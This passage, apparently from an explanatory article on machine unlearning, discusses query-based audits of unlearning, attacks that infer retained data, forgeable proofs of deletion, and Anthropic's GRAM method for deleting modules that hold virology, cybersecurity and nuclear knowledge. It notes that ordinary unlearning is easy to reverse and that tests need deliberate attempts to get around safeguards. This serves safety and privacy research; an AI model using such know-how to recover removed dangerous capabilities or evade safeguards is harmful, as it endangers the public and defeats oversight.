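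The experiments give more direct support. In small convex models, the worst leaks were consistently larger than the bound without its error terms. Tang and colleagues then tested neural networks on shopping records and CIFAR-10. As the auditor asked more questions, it got better at both detecting incomplete unlearning and guessing which records the company had kept. Adding noise to the answers didn't remove the trade-off, because the auditor could make up for the noise by asking more questions.

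The privacy risk here falls on people whose data remain in the model, not on those who asked for deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes a related risk, in which someone learns about the retained data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. A privacy audit should therefore check both groups, as *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) does. That paper reports that most existing unlearning methods don't protect people's records satisfactorily.

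A company could instead offer cryptographic evidence that it ran the unlearning procedure, so the auditor would need fewer queries or none. Tang and colleagues note that other researchers have found ways to forge some of this evidence. They consider it an open problem to design an audit that catches cheating, resists forgery and protects the retained data.

### Keeping the knowledge separate from the start

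Keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start, as Shone and Dunlap suggest, could avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to do this called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training updates only the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards should remove the virology knowledge. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations.

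GRAM was tested on children's stories sorted by topic, and then on a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects in the second test were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject, and it didn't harm general performance. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning was also about as hard as it was with the separately trained models, whereas an ordinary unlearning method was easy to reverse. GRAM matched the separately trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

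This study gives better evidence of removal than a membership score does, because it includes both a model never trained on the data and a recovery test. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted the next word, not whether they could complete practical tasks. A model that is bad at predicting virology papers might still be able to plan an experiment from its general knowledge of biology. The comparison model might too, so matching it wouldn't show that either model is safe.

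GRAM also depends on sorting the training data correctly. If a virology paper is mislabeled as general text, the general weights learn from it, and deleting the module won't remove what they learned. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. It hasn't tested GRAM at the scale of its largest models or used it in any commercial model.

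### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table separates four claims that a developer might make after unlearning.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a membership test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell from the model that this record was in the training data. | A strong test that could detect the record before unlearning, a well-matched group of unseen records, and results at a low false-positive rate | The main evidence, though a stronger attack may still succeed |
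| The record no longer influences the model. | Retraining without the record, or a proof whose assumptions hold for this model, with documentation that lets an outsider check the procedure | It can expose a failed deletion but can't prove a successful one. |
| Users can't get the deployed product to perform this task. | New tasks in many forms, repeated attempts and deliberate efforts to get around the safeguards, with the tools that users will have | No direct evidence |
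| The capability is gone from the weights. | Failure on new tasks without output filters, no sign of hidden knowledge in the model's rankings or internal signals, and relearning no faster than in a comparable model that never had the capability | No direct evidence, since a model with the full capability can score 0.5 |
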